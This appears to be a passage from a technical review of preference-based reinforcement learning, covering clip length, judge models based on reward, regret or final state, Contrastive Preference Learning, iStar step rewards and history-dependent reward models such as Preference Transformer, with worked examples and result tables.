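In several experiments with scripted judges, longer segments worked better. In *PEBBLE* (2021), an agent learned more from segments than from single steps. *LEMUR* (2026) tested lengths of 1, 35 and 50 steps with 300 comparisons per judge and found that longer segments helped, although the method still worked with short ones. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), lengthening segments from 50 to 200 steps made little difference. Knox and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 20, and longer segments helped a lot in some conditions and slightly or not at all in others.

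If the number of comparisons is fixed, long segments are better because each verdict covers more behaviour. But it is more realistic to treat human time as the limit. Using short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that used whole trajectories, with less than ten times as much human time.

There is less evidence about what people can judge. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) limited clips to 200 steps in a study where participants rated a simulated one-legged robot. Clips of 50 steps were too short to assess the behaviour, and much longer ones tend to make reward learning harder. Step counts don't transfer between tasks because the number of steps per second varies.

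Very short clips can also be unpleasant to judge. *PREFAB* (2026) asked people to label their own emotions, and used clips of at least five seconds because people usually take one to three seconds to register and report a feeling. Participants could follow clips near that minimum but did not find them comfortable to label. Judging a robot may involve less delay than reporting an emotion, so five seconds is only a rough guide.

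A judge can miss brief events in a long clip. Annotators for *RoboGaze* (2026) marked failures in generated robot videos lasting 5 to 149 seconds. Some of these failures, such as a hand passing through a cup, last a fraction of a second, so a video can seem fine as a whole despite a serious error. Taranovic and colleagues chose short segments because they consider it hard to reliably collect people's preferences over long trajectories.

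A development team can look for a suitable length for its own game with a small test. Several people judge the same pairs of segments at different lengths, and the team chooses the shortest length at which their agreement stops rising.

### Cutting at events

A fixed-length segment will sometimes split a single action or join the end of one to the start of another. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) draw on event segmentation theory from cognitive science, which holds that people understand behaviour by dividing it into events. They argue that comparisons across event boundaries take more mental effort and produce less reliable answers.

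Software can look for segment boundaries in several ways. *PRIMT* (2025) searches for points where a robot's motion changes, for instance from reaching to grasping, and uses a penalty to control how many cuts it makes. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) trains a model to predict the next action and cuts where its prediction is poor, on the assumption that the agent has switched to another skill. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to divide expert videos into stages. Because the model sometimes makes too many or too few cuts, the method chooses a number of stages that is typical across several videos.

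Automatic cuts do not always match how people divide a task. In one example from *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks $(ST)^2$* (2025), an algorithm put parts of fetching a milk carton and placing it on a shelf into the same segment, whereas users' cuts often followed the steps of the task. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) used human annotators for furniture assembly but could use prewritten code for Meta-World. Marking boundaries by hand is slow. In a study for *ARM* (2026), five annotators marked subtask boundaries in 100 samples per eight-hour shift, compared with 250 when they only had to say whether the robot was making progress, standing still or going backwards.

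Event-based cuts also produce segments of unequal length, which provide some evidence about the free constant in the reward model. Liu and colleagues' theory counts against unequal lengths, but it doesn't account for judges understanding event-based clips better, which might justify them.

STAIR keeps segments at a fixed length and changes which ones the judge compares. It learns from the agent's own episodes how hard it is to get from one state to another, and uses this difficulty as a distance to pair segments from similar stages of the task. If judges always prefer later stages, comparing a grasp with an approach does not show which grasp is better. Luan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of comparisons wasted in this way grows with the square of the number of stages.

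They also tested whether people have such a preference by showing labellers pairs of 20-step clips of a simulated robot opening a window and asking which clip did more for the task. The labellers clearly favoured clips that started later. Every clip came from an expert policy, so the choices probably reflected how far the robot had got more than how well it was acting.

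## Whether a preference reflects reward, advantage or the state reached

Credit assignment depends on whether a judge responds to how well a robot acts or to how far it has got, because a reward model assigns each step the number that best explains the judge's choices. That number estimates a reward if the judge adds up rewards and an advantage if the judge assesses decisions, and the agent should use the two differently.

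### Three judges in a corridor

Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes that the judge compares the rewards collected during each clip. Knox and colleagues call this the partial-return model. In 2022 they proposed an alternative, the regret model, in which the judge compares how far each clip falls short of optimal behaviour.

Write $V^*(s)$ for the return from state $s$ under optimal play, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then plays optimally. The optimal advantage $A^* = Q^* - V^*$ is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The regret of a clip is

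$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

and the probability that the judge prefers the first clip is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{\sigma^1} A^* - \sum_{\sigma^2} A^*\Big)$$

The model subtracts the first clip's regret from the second's, so it predicts that the judge tends to prefer the clip with less regret, which is the one with the larger sum of advantages. If the subtraction were reversed, the model would predict that judges prefer the worse clip.

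When every action has a predictable result, the values of the states in the middle cancel, and the regret depends only on the two ends of the clip and the rewards between them:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Suppose a robot in a corridor loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so that $V^*$ is minus the number of steps left. Two clips start six steps from the goal and last two steps each. In the first, the robot walks towards the goal and ends four steps away. In the second, it walks away from the goal and ends eight steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The first clip's regret is $-6-(-2-4)=0$ and the second's is $-6-(-2-8)=4$. Each step away from the goal has an advantage of −2, because it wastes one step and requires another to undo it. The regret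 model therefore predicts that 98 per cent of judges prefer the first clip.

A judge may also care mainly about where a clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a model based on bootstrapped return, which is the reward in the clip plus the value the judge expects from its final state. A judge who fits this model agrees with the regret judge when both clips start in the same place. They may disagree when the starting places differ, as when one robot walks from ten steps away from the goal to eight and another retreats from three steps away to five. The table gives the predicted share of judges who prefer the robot walking towards the goal.

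| What the judge compares | Both clips start 6 steps away | Approach from 10 steps, retreat from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | 50% | 50% |
| Regret | 98% | 98% |
| Reward plus value of the final state | 98% | 5% |

The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. An agent that attacks a much stronger opponent and wins through a lucky hit gets a high reward, but the attack was a bad decision and has high regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how researchers train them and word the question.

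### What people responded to

Knox and colleagues used the delivery game mentioned earlier to find out which model describes people better. A van on a ten-by-ten grid earns 50 dollars at its destination, loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and pays a dollar or two for most moves. Participants played practice maps that taught them these amounts, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 50 people.

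With one scale factor fitted for each model, the average loss on held-out answers was 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means that the partial-return model gave a probability of roughly 54 per cent to the answer a participant chose, and the regret model gave it roughly 57 per cent. Neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because participants could also call two clips equal.

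In a second test, which used pairs with the same difference in reward, participants tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with rank correlations of about 0.3 or higher. This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a clip. It doesn't distinguish the regret judge from one who looks mainly at the final state, because the test combined the values of the starting and final states into one number.

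The choice of model affected the trained policies mainly when data were scarce. The regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the other model with about 18 to 90 comparisons, but both always produced one with 181 or more.

The regret model may fail when a judge doesn't know what optimal behaviour looks like. If a judge doesn't know that a shortcut exists, for example, an agent on the long route appears to have no regret. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they designed their game so that bad moves are easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out from most squares. The regret model still did better. But the participants knew every reward in dollars and could see the whole map, which is very different from judging a combat game whose best tactics nobody has found yet.

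In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that priming people about an agent's capabilities also changed their preferences. Someone watching a clumsy robot may therefore judge it against what that robot could plausibly do rather than against perfect behavior, as Assmus and colleagues assume the judge does in SP3O. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows that if people choose by bootstrapped return, an algorithm can infer their goals even when their beliefs about the environment are wrong. Inferring goals from advantages requires those beliefs to be correct.

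### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Most systems still use the partial-return model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* attributes the model's appeal to its simplicity and the amount of research already built on it. Learning a reward under the regret model is harder because the optimal values change whenever the learned reward does.

In 2023, Knox and colleagues asked what goes wrong if judges respond to regret but the training algorithm assumes partial return. Both models express the probability of a preference as a sigmoid of the difference between two sums over steps. The network therefore learns an approximation of $A^*$, which the algorithm then treats as a reward.

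An agent can use the exact optimal advantage as its reward without changing which behavior is optimal. In every state the best action scores 0 and any worse action scores less, so the total is at most 0, and an agent reaches 0 only by acting optimally throughout. The discount factor makes no difference, because the highest possible return from every state is 0.

The advantage is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with the optimal value as the potential. In the corridor, moving from six steps away to five scores $-1+(-5)-(-6)=0$. Because each score already includes the action's long-term consequences, the agent has less to learn. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from the advantages than from the true reward, even when the advantages were estimated from 100,000 scripted comparisons.

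Errors in the learned scores can undo this, and one source of error is the constant that comparisons of equal-length clips leave undetermined. Along a loop the state values cancel, so the advantages add up to the loop's true reward. For example, one step away from the goal and one step back total −2. Suppose every learned score is 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal then scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5, so each round trip earns 1 point, and an agent that maximises its undiscounted total walks back and forth forever. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state still walks to the goal. If the true reward per step were −0.01 instead of −1, an error of 0.02 would be enough to make the round trip's total positive.

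Knox and colleagues removed the problem by shifting the scores in each state so that the highest was exactly 0. In 90 grid worlds, the two kinds of agent then performed identically. They advise against this fix in practice because it could change the best policy if the judges had actually responded to reward.

They also reinterpret chatbot training. A chatbot picks the response with the highest score and ignores later turns. This is odd if the score is a reward, since later rewards should count too, but it is correct if the score is an advantage.

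### Reading credit from the policy

If judges respond to advantages, and the agent only needs to identify the action with the highest advantage, the reward model is unnecessary. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

Their derivation starts from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. It maximises the expected sum of

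$$\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With a finite list of actions, the best policy and the value of a state are

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q^*(s,a')/\alpha)}, \qquad V^*(s) = \alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp(Q^*(s,a')/\alpha)$$

The denominator on the left equals $\exp(V^*(s)/\alpha)$, so the policy simplifies to $\exp(A^*(s,a)/\alpha)$, and therefore

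$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

An action's advantage is thus its log-probability under the best policy, times a constant. Putting this into the regret model, with discounting, gives the loss for a preferred clip $\sigma^+$ and a rejected clip $\sigma^-$:

$$\mathcal L = -\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

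A policy that walks towards the goal in the corridor with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1 assigns the first pair of clips probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01. With $\alpha=\gamma=1$, the loss treats these probabilities as a prediction that 81 judges in 82 prefer the clip that approaches the goal. When each clip contains one action and both start from the same state, a version of the loss with a fixed reference policy becomes direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method for training language models on pairs of responses.

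Let $\hat P$ be the predicted probability of the judge's actual choice. Training on this loss raises the log-probability of the action at step $t$ of the winning clip in proportion to $\alpha\gamma^t(1-\hat P)$, and lowers that of the action at step $t$ of the losing clip by the same formula. Without discounting, every step in a clip gets an equal push, as in a reward model. With $\gamma=0.99$, the last of 64 steps gets 53 per cent of the first step's push, whether or not it was decisive. Differences between actions emerge through the links between clips, as before, and also because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. PAWS, by contrast, keeps its advantages in a separate network.

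Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six Meta-World tasks with 64-step segments. A script labelled the comparisons using a trained expert's advantage estimates, so the labels followed the regret model by design. With 10,000 comparisons and numerical state readings, the method beat a reward model combined with offline reinforcement learning in five of the six tasks. With camera images, the two were about equal on most tasks, but the method trained 1.6 times faster and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

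They also used human labels for two simulated robots, with 100 comparisons for each expert dataset and 500 for each replay dataset. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Contrastive Preference Learning | Step-by-step reward model | Transformer reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 109 | 89 | 87 |
| Hopper, replay | 72 | 60 | 79 |
| Walker, expert | 109 | 100 | 110 |
| Walker, replay | 48 | 72 | 77 |

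Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker result was poor because one person labelled those clips using rules planned in advance, which may not match the regret model. That is plausible, but researchers usually can't check a judge's private rule before choosing a training method. The comparison also tests more than the loss, because they first trained a model to predict the judge's choices and used it to label many extra pairs. Later research, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), has built on the method.

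### Step rewards for language-model agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use log-probabilities to supplement ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method, iStar, trains language models that act over many turns. The agent makes eight attempts at the same task, and a program or another language model sorts them into successes and failures. A second model $\pi_\phi$, which usually starts as a copy of the agent, then learns from pairs of a successful and a failed attempt. The reward for turn $t$ is

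$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}$$

where $x$ is the task, $o_{1:t}$ is what the agent has observed so far and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent before its latest update. The second model's training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the sums of these rewards. If it makes an action twice as likely as the agent did, the reward is positive, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it comes to about 0.035.

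The agent's update credits each turn with the sum of a shared term and an individual term. The shared term is the number of standard deviations by which the attempt's outcome exceeds the average of the eight attempts. The individual term is the number of standard deviations by which the turn's reward exceeds the average for all turns in the group. For example, if an attempt is one standard deviation above average, a turn in it that is half a standard deviation below average gets a credit of 0.5.

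Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. These averages come from three runs:

| Training method | WebShop success | Sokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the whole attempt only | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| Comparing actions taken from identical states | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

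The lead over the second method is clear in Sokoban but within the variation between runs in WebShop. In SOTOPIA, where agents pursue private goals in conversation, Liu and colleagues report improvements of 14 and 48 per cent on hard scenarios. The scores, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.14 points (from 7.92 to 8.06) and 0.48 points (from 6.68 to 7.16), so the actual improvements are about 2 and 7 per cent. Another language model, GPT-4o, did the scoring.

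A step in iStar is a whole turn, in which the agent writes out its reasoning and then chooses one action, such as moving up or clicking on a product. An attempt therefore contains far fewer steps than even a short stretch of real-time play. When the second model rewarded single tokens instead of whole turns, success fell from 89 to 82 per cent in WebShop and from 93 to 89 per cent in Sokoban, though each figure comes from one run. Smaller units of credit also did worse in the PAWS experiments. These results give little reason to expect that iStar would work on joystick movements unless they were grouped.

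The evidence that iStar credits the right turns is indirect. Step rewards rose early in training, success rose later, and attempts became shorter. Sokoban would allow a direct test, since a solver can identify the push that makes a puzzle unsolvable, and that push should get a low reward.

### Whether the ambiguity goes away

Contrastive Preference Learning removes the free constant, because adding the same amount to every log-probability would mean the probabilities in each state no longer sum to 1. It also has no second stage in which an agent could exploit a learned reward by repeating a loop that gains reward each time. Hejna and colleagues prove that the result is always the optimal policy for some reward function, though that function may not be the judge's.

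With unlimited data, the learned credit for each step would match the judge's. The proof relies on the requirement that action probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the comparisons determine the total credit for every possible clip of $k$ steps. Summing the probabilities over all possible last actions gives 1, so the last step drops out, leaving the totals for clips of $k-1$ steps. Repeating this gives the credit for single steps. But the argument requires comparisons that cover every possible clip, including every alternative last action, and a judge who follows the regret model.

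With a limited set of clips, the earlier ambiguity reappears in the policy. In a shortened door clip, the agent approaches the switch and then presses it. One policy approaches with probability 0.9 and presses with probability 0.4, while another approaches with probability 0.4 and presses with probability 0.9. Both give the clip a probability of 0.36, so without discounting, this clip does not distinguish them. But an agent that starts next to the switch presses it 40 per cent of the time under the first policy and 90 per cent under the second.

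Preferences also don't determine how likely a policy should be to take actions that nobody judged. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, where judges compare only the first two and split evenly. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these judgments perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes the unjudged action. They address this by multiplying the losing clip's total by a number between 0 and 1, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the algorithm's designer, rather than the judges, decides how to treat unjudged actions.

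The same limit applies to iStar, since its comparisons constrain only the total reward of an attempt. *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presented an earlier version called OPRL, claimed that each step reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's contribution. The theorem behind this claim equates totals, so any other division of reward among the steps with the same totals would also satisfy it. The 2026 version claims only that the training loss is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry model with step rewards. The division matters because iStar calculates the individual part of a turn's credit from that turn's reward, without counting later rewards. The damage is limited because every turn also shares in the outcome of the attempt, and because the agent keeps making new attempts, which can reveal that a turn earned too much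 credit.

A policy trained directly also depends on the assumption about what the judge evaluates. In the corridor, a judge who looks at the final state prefers the robot that retreats from three steps away to the one that approaches from ten. Contrastive Preference Learning then makes the retreat more likely. Other comparisons can correct this, but a development team can also avoid the problem by saving a game state and recording both clips from there. The value of the starting state then cancels, so judging by regret and judging by the final state favor the same clip, provided that actions have predictable results and the judge values the final states correctly.

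## Reward models that use history and weight the steps

Most of the reward models described so far score a step from the agent's situation and action at that moment. This fails when the value of a step depends on what the agent did earlier. Suppose a treasure in a game pays 1 point for every step the agent spends beside it, but only if the agent has already collected a key. The agent observes its position and nothing else. Take three episodes:

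| What the agent does | Return |
|---|---|
| Spends 1 step in the key zone, then 40 beside the treasure | 40 |
| Spends 40 steps beside the treasure without the key | 0 |
| Spends 1 step in the key zone, then 10 beside the treasure | 10 |

A reward based on position assigns one value to every step in the key zone and one to every step beside the treasure. If all other positions are worth 0, the treasure must also be worth 0 to fit the episode without the key. The key zone would then have to be worth both 40 and 10. The least-squares fit gives the key zone about 19.5 per step and the treasure 0.22, so an agent trained on this reward would do best to stay in the key zone forever.

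A developer who foresees this can add a flag for the key to the agent's observations, and an ordinary reward model then works. Learning from history is useful when nobody knows in advance which past events the judge will care about.

### A labelled bag of unlabelled steps

The key task comes from Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. They give the reward an extra input, a hidden state $h$ that summarises the past:

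$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Here $G$ is the return and $\delta$ updates the hidden state after each step. Both $R$ and $\delta$ have to be learned. The hidden state may represent something in the game, such as the key, or something in the judge, such as a mood or a tendency to remember endings best. If the model captures a judge's bias towards endings, an agent trained on its rewards could learn to finish well and neglect the middle.

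Early and colleagues point out that this is a case of multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which labels belong to "bags" of items rather than to individual items. The trajectory is the bag, its steps are the items, and the return is the label. The simplest multiple instance learning methods ignore the order of the items, so they couldn't distinguish collecting the key before the treasure from collecting it afterwards. Early and colleagues therefore use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a vector that serves as its memory. In their experiments, this vector holds only two numbers.

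They compare three ways of getting step rewards from the LSTM:

- **Differencing** trains the network to predict the return from its memory at the end of the trajectory. Afterwards, it predicts a return for every partial trajectory and takes the differences. If the prediction rises from 3 to 4 at some step, that step gets a reward of 1.
- **Summing** makes the network output a reward at every step and trains the sum to match the return.
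- **Summing with a shortcut** also feeds the current state and action directly into the layers that output the reward, so the memory only has to store the past.

The tests used five tasks. Besides Key, there was Timer, where a treasure subtracts points for 50 steps and then adds them; Moving, where the treasure slides from side to side; and Charger, where the treasure gives points in proportion to the time the agent has spent charging up. In each of these tasks, the agent saw only its position, and episodes lasted 100 steps. In the fifth task, adapted from the game Lunar Lander, a spacecraft had to spend 50 steps on a landing pad and then take off and hover.

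A script labelled every trajectory with its exact return, which is much more informative than a comparison between trajectories. The Key models learned from 5,000 trajectories, selected so that half reached the treasure with the key. The table shows mean squared errors on unseen Key trajectories, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | Error in the return | Error in the step rewards |
|---|---|---|
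| Position only | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Differencing | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Summing | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Summing with a shortcut | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The differencing model predicted returns at least as well as the other methods, but its step rewards were almost as inaccurate as those of the model that saw only position. Its training loss does not include the predictions for partial trajectories, so these can be wrong without being corrected. On average across the tasks, the summing model with a shortcut predicted both returns and step rewards best. It was also fairly robust to noise. On nearly every measure, at least 30 per cent of the labels had to be swapped before it did as badly as the position-only model did with clean labels.

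The loss doesn't guarantee accurate step rewards, even when the model sums them to score a trajectory. An LSTM could count the steps beside the treasure and assign the whole return to the last step of the episode, and every total would still be correct. A history-dependent reward allows more of these solutions than a Markovian one, because the same position can receive different rewards in different clips. The good results probably depend a lot on the LSTM's tiny memory and on the fact that rewarding each treasure step as it happens is the simpler rule to learn.

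### Why the agent needs the memory too

An agent halfway between the key and the treasure should walk to the treasure if it has the key and go back for it if it doesn't. A policy that sees only the agent's position has to use the same action probabilities in both cases, however accurate its rewards are. When Early and colleagues trained agents on the true reward but withheld the hidden state, the agents did poorly.

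They solve this by adding the LSTM's memory to the agent's observation at every step. The same network then supplies the reward and the information the agent needs to predict it. In the Key task, the learned model gives reward for steps beside the treasure but none for picking up the key. The reinforcement learning algorithm still has to discover that the key matters, which it can do by learning that the same position has a higher value once the memory records a key.

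Agents trained with the shortcut model did best overall and came closest to matching agents that had the true reward and the true hidden state. In Timer and Lunar Lander they did better than those agents, possibly because the learned memory was easier to use. Among agents trained on a learned reward, only these reliably hovered in Lunar Lander. However, many of the reward models for that task got stuck during training. The reported results use the best five of ten, chosen by their error on the true step rewards, which a team working with human judges would not have.

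An agent's own recent history may be too short to include relevant earlier events. The *Bleeding Edge* agent's 32 frames cover about three seconds, so a key collected ten seconds ago would be missing from them unless the screen still showed it.

### Preference Transformer

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) applied history-dependent rewards to human comparisons. It also weighted each step, because a few striking moments may determine which clip a person prefers.

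The model is a transformer, a network that relates the items in a sequence through attention: it computes weights over the items and takes a weighted average of what they contain. Its first layers are causal, which means that the output for step $t$ depends only on steps up to $t$. From that output the model computes a reward $\hat r_t$. A further attention layer is bidirectional, so it sees the whole clip. For each step $i$ of a clip with $H$ steps, this layer produces a set of weights over all the steps that add up to 1. The model averages these sets to get one weight per step:

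$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \operatorname{softmax}_t\big(\langle q_i, k_t\rangle\big), \qquad \text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The vectors $q_i$ and $k_t$ are learned summaries of steps $i$ and $t$, and the weight is larger when they match. The score replaces the plain sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry model, and the loss is otherwise unchanged.

In a made-up example, two clips each last four steps. In clip A, the agent moves for two steps, picks up a key and then stands still. In clip B, it paces back and forth next to the key.

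| Step | A: reward | A: weight | A: product | B: reward | B: weight | B: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 8 | 1 | 2.0 |

The scores differ by 0.8, so the model predicts that 69 per cent of judges prefer clip A. If a judge chooses A, training raises the reward for each step in A in proportion to $w_t(1-\hat P)$, where $\hat P$ is the predicted probability of that choice. The reward for picking up the key therefore rises seven times as much as the reward for any other step in the clip. Training an ordinary reward model would raise all four rewards equally.

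Because the weights add up to 1, the score is a weighted average of the rewards, so adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the score of any clip by $c$, whatever its length. Comparisons between clips of different lengths therefore provide no evidence about the free constant in this model, though they provide some in an ordinary reward model.

### Results with human labels

Kim and colleagues compared 100-step clips themselves, giving between 100 and 1,000 labels per dataset. Each clip lasted three seconds. In AntMaze, their instructions were to mark down a robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot. They then trained agents from recordings with a standard offline algorithm. The baselines were a Markovian reward model and a version of the LSTM shortcut model, adapted to learn from comparisons. These are the average scores,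 with higher being better:

| Tasks | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion (4) | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Manipulation (4) | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

Preference Transformer's lead in AntMaze is large, although on the hardest dataset it scored only 20, compared with 44 for the true reward. Most of its locomotion lead over the Markovian model comes from one hopper dataset, on which it scored 85 and the Markovian model scored 12. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks from 21 points to 4. In manipulation the differences are small, and the Markovian model did better on one of the four datasets.

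With labels scripted from the true reward, the AntMaze averages were 26 for the Markovian model, 39 for the LSTM and 50 for Preference Transformer. In locomotion, the LSTM scored 86 and the other two scored 80. With human labels instead of scripted ones, both baselines did worse in both groups of tasks, while Preference Transformer did about the same or slightly better. This suggests that Preference Transformer captures something in human judgments that the simpler models miss.

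It is less clear that the improvement comes from using history. AntMaze doesn't require memory as the Key task does, since the robot's current position and velocity already show whether it is heading towards the goal. Preference Transformer also had a large lead there with scripted labels, even though the rule that generates them is Markovian by construction. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history lets the model learn a reward that guides the agent more smoothly. But the experiment adds history, changes the type of network and adds the weights all at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

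A hopper doing double backflips is a better example of a history-dependent goal, because a judge has to count rotations. With 300 human comparisons, an agent trained on Preference Transformer's rewards learned the double backflip, and an agent trained on a Markovian reward did not.

In the main experiments, the policy's only input was the current state, even though its rewards depended on up to 100 past steps. Kim and colleagues also tried adding the previous step's predicted reward to the input. Average scores fell from 49 to 38 in AntMaze and from 84 to 77 in locomotion, perhaps because the researchers kept settings tuned for Markovian problems. One past reward is also a poor substitute for memory, since in the Key task it would be zero all the way to the treasure, whether or not the agent had the key.

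### The agent never receives the weights

The comparisons constrain the products $w_t\hat r_t$, but Kim and colleagues train the policy on $\hat r_t$ alone. In the four-step example, the preference model scores clip A at 2.8 and clip B at 2.0. The unweighted rewards sum to 4 for clip A and 8 for clip B, so an agent that maximizes their sum learns to pace beside the key.

Low-weight steps are a particular risk. A step with a weight of 0.01 and a reward of 20 adds only 0.2 to a clip's score, so training does little to correct the reward if it is wrong. But the agent still receives the full 20 every time it repeats the step. The Reacher arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments learned to spin for a similar reason.

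The way the model supplies rewards adds a second mismatch. At each step, it reads the latest 100 steps and outputs the reward for the last one, so after the start of an episode, every reward the agent receives comes from the final position in the window. In training, that position supplied one reward in a hundred, and if its weight was low, the comparisons had little influence on its reward. The network shares most of its parameters across positions, which should limit the effect.

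Multiplying the weights back in is difficult. A step's weight depends on what happens later in the clip, which an agent learning by trial and error doesn't yet know. Recorded data include the later steps, but a step belongs to many overlapping windows and can have a different weight in each. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in reinforcement learning to future research. Their good AntMaze results show that the method can work despite the mismatch, though they did not test whether removing it would help.

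Two successors avoid the first mismatch by summing history-dependent rewards without separate weights, so they predict preferences from the same kind of reward that the policy receives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PrefMMT*, process states and actions in separate streams before combining them, and report better results than Preference Transformer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, give this model four sets of reward layers and blend their outputs differently for each clip, to allow for judges with different standards. They tested both models against a Markovian one, using labels from 100 crowdsourced annotators for AntMaze and locomotion and 10 for Meta-World.

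| Average score | Markovian | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Locomotion | 60.7 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Meta-World | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

This is stronger evidence that history helps than the original experiment, because the judges were not the researchers and the advantage over the Markovian model appears in all three groups. It also shows that a model can do well without explicit step weights. PrefMoE's additional gain seems to come mostly from handling disagreement, since its lead over PrefMMT in locomotion nearly disappeared when the labels came from only 10 annotators. History does not always help. For closing a window, a routine movement that annotators judged in much the same way, the Markovian model scored 75 and the other two 74.

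### Do the weights find the steps that mattered?

Kim and colleagues' evidence that the weights are meaningful consists of example clips. In one AntMaze clip, the weight rises sharply as the robot turns towards the goal, and in another it rises as the robot flips over. A person would probably notice both moments. But the examples do not show how often the weights rise at unimportant moments, or whether the judge would have decided differently if the robot had not turned.

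The design adds to this doubt because each reward can draw on everything that has happened up to that step. A large weight just after a fall may therefore reflect information about the fall or about something well before it. In the four-step example, the network could put a weight of 1 on the last step of each clip, with rewards of 2.8 and 2.0, and predict the preference equally well. The comparisons therefore don't determine the weights, just as they don't determine how a plain sum is divided among the steps.

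*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, groups these weights with those of Hindsight PRIOR, which come from a model trained to predict the next state rather than from the preferences. In both cases, attention weights describe how a network combines its inputs, but they don't show whether a heavily weighted step caused the preference.

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports less benefit from Preference Transformer than the original experiments did. Over eight Meta-World tasks with 100 scripted comparisons each, agents trained with Preference Transformer succeed 34 per cent of the time on average, and those trained with a Markovian reward model succeed 45 per cent of the time. With 200 comparisons, the averages are 39 and 42 per cent. The paper also plots the rewards for a clip of a robot arm closing a box.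 Preference Transformer's rewards vary more from step to step than the Markovian model's, which are nearly flat, but they still differ substantially from the true reward. The plot is weaker evidence than the success rates because it covers only one clip, and harmless shaping can also make a reward differ from the true one.

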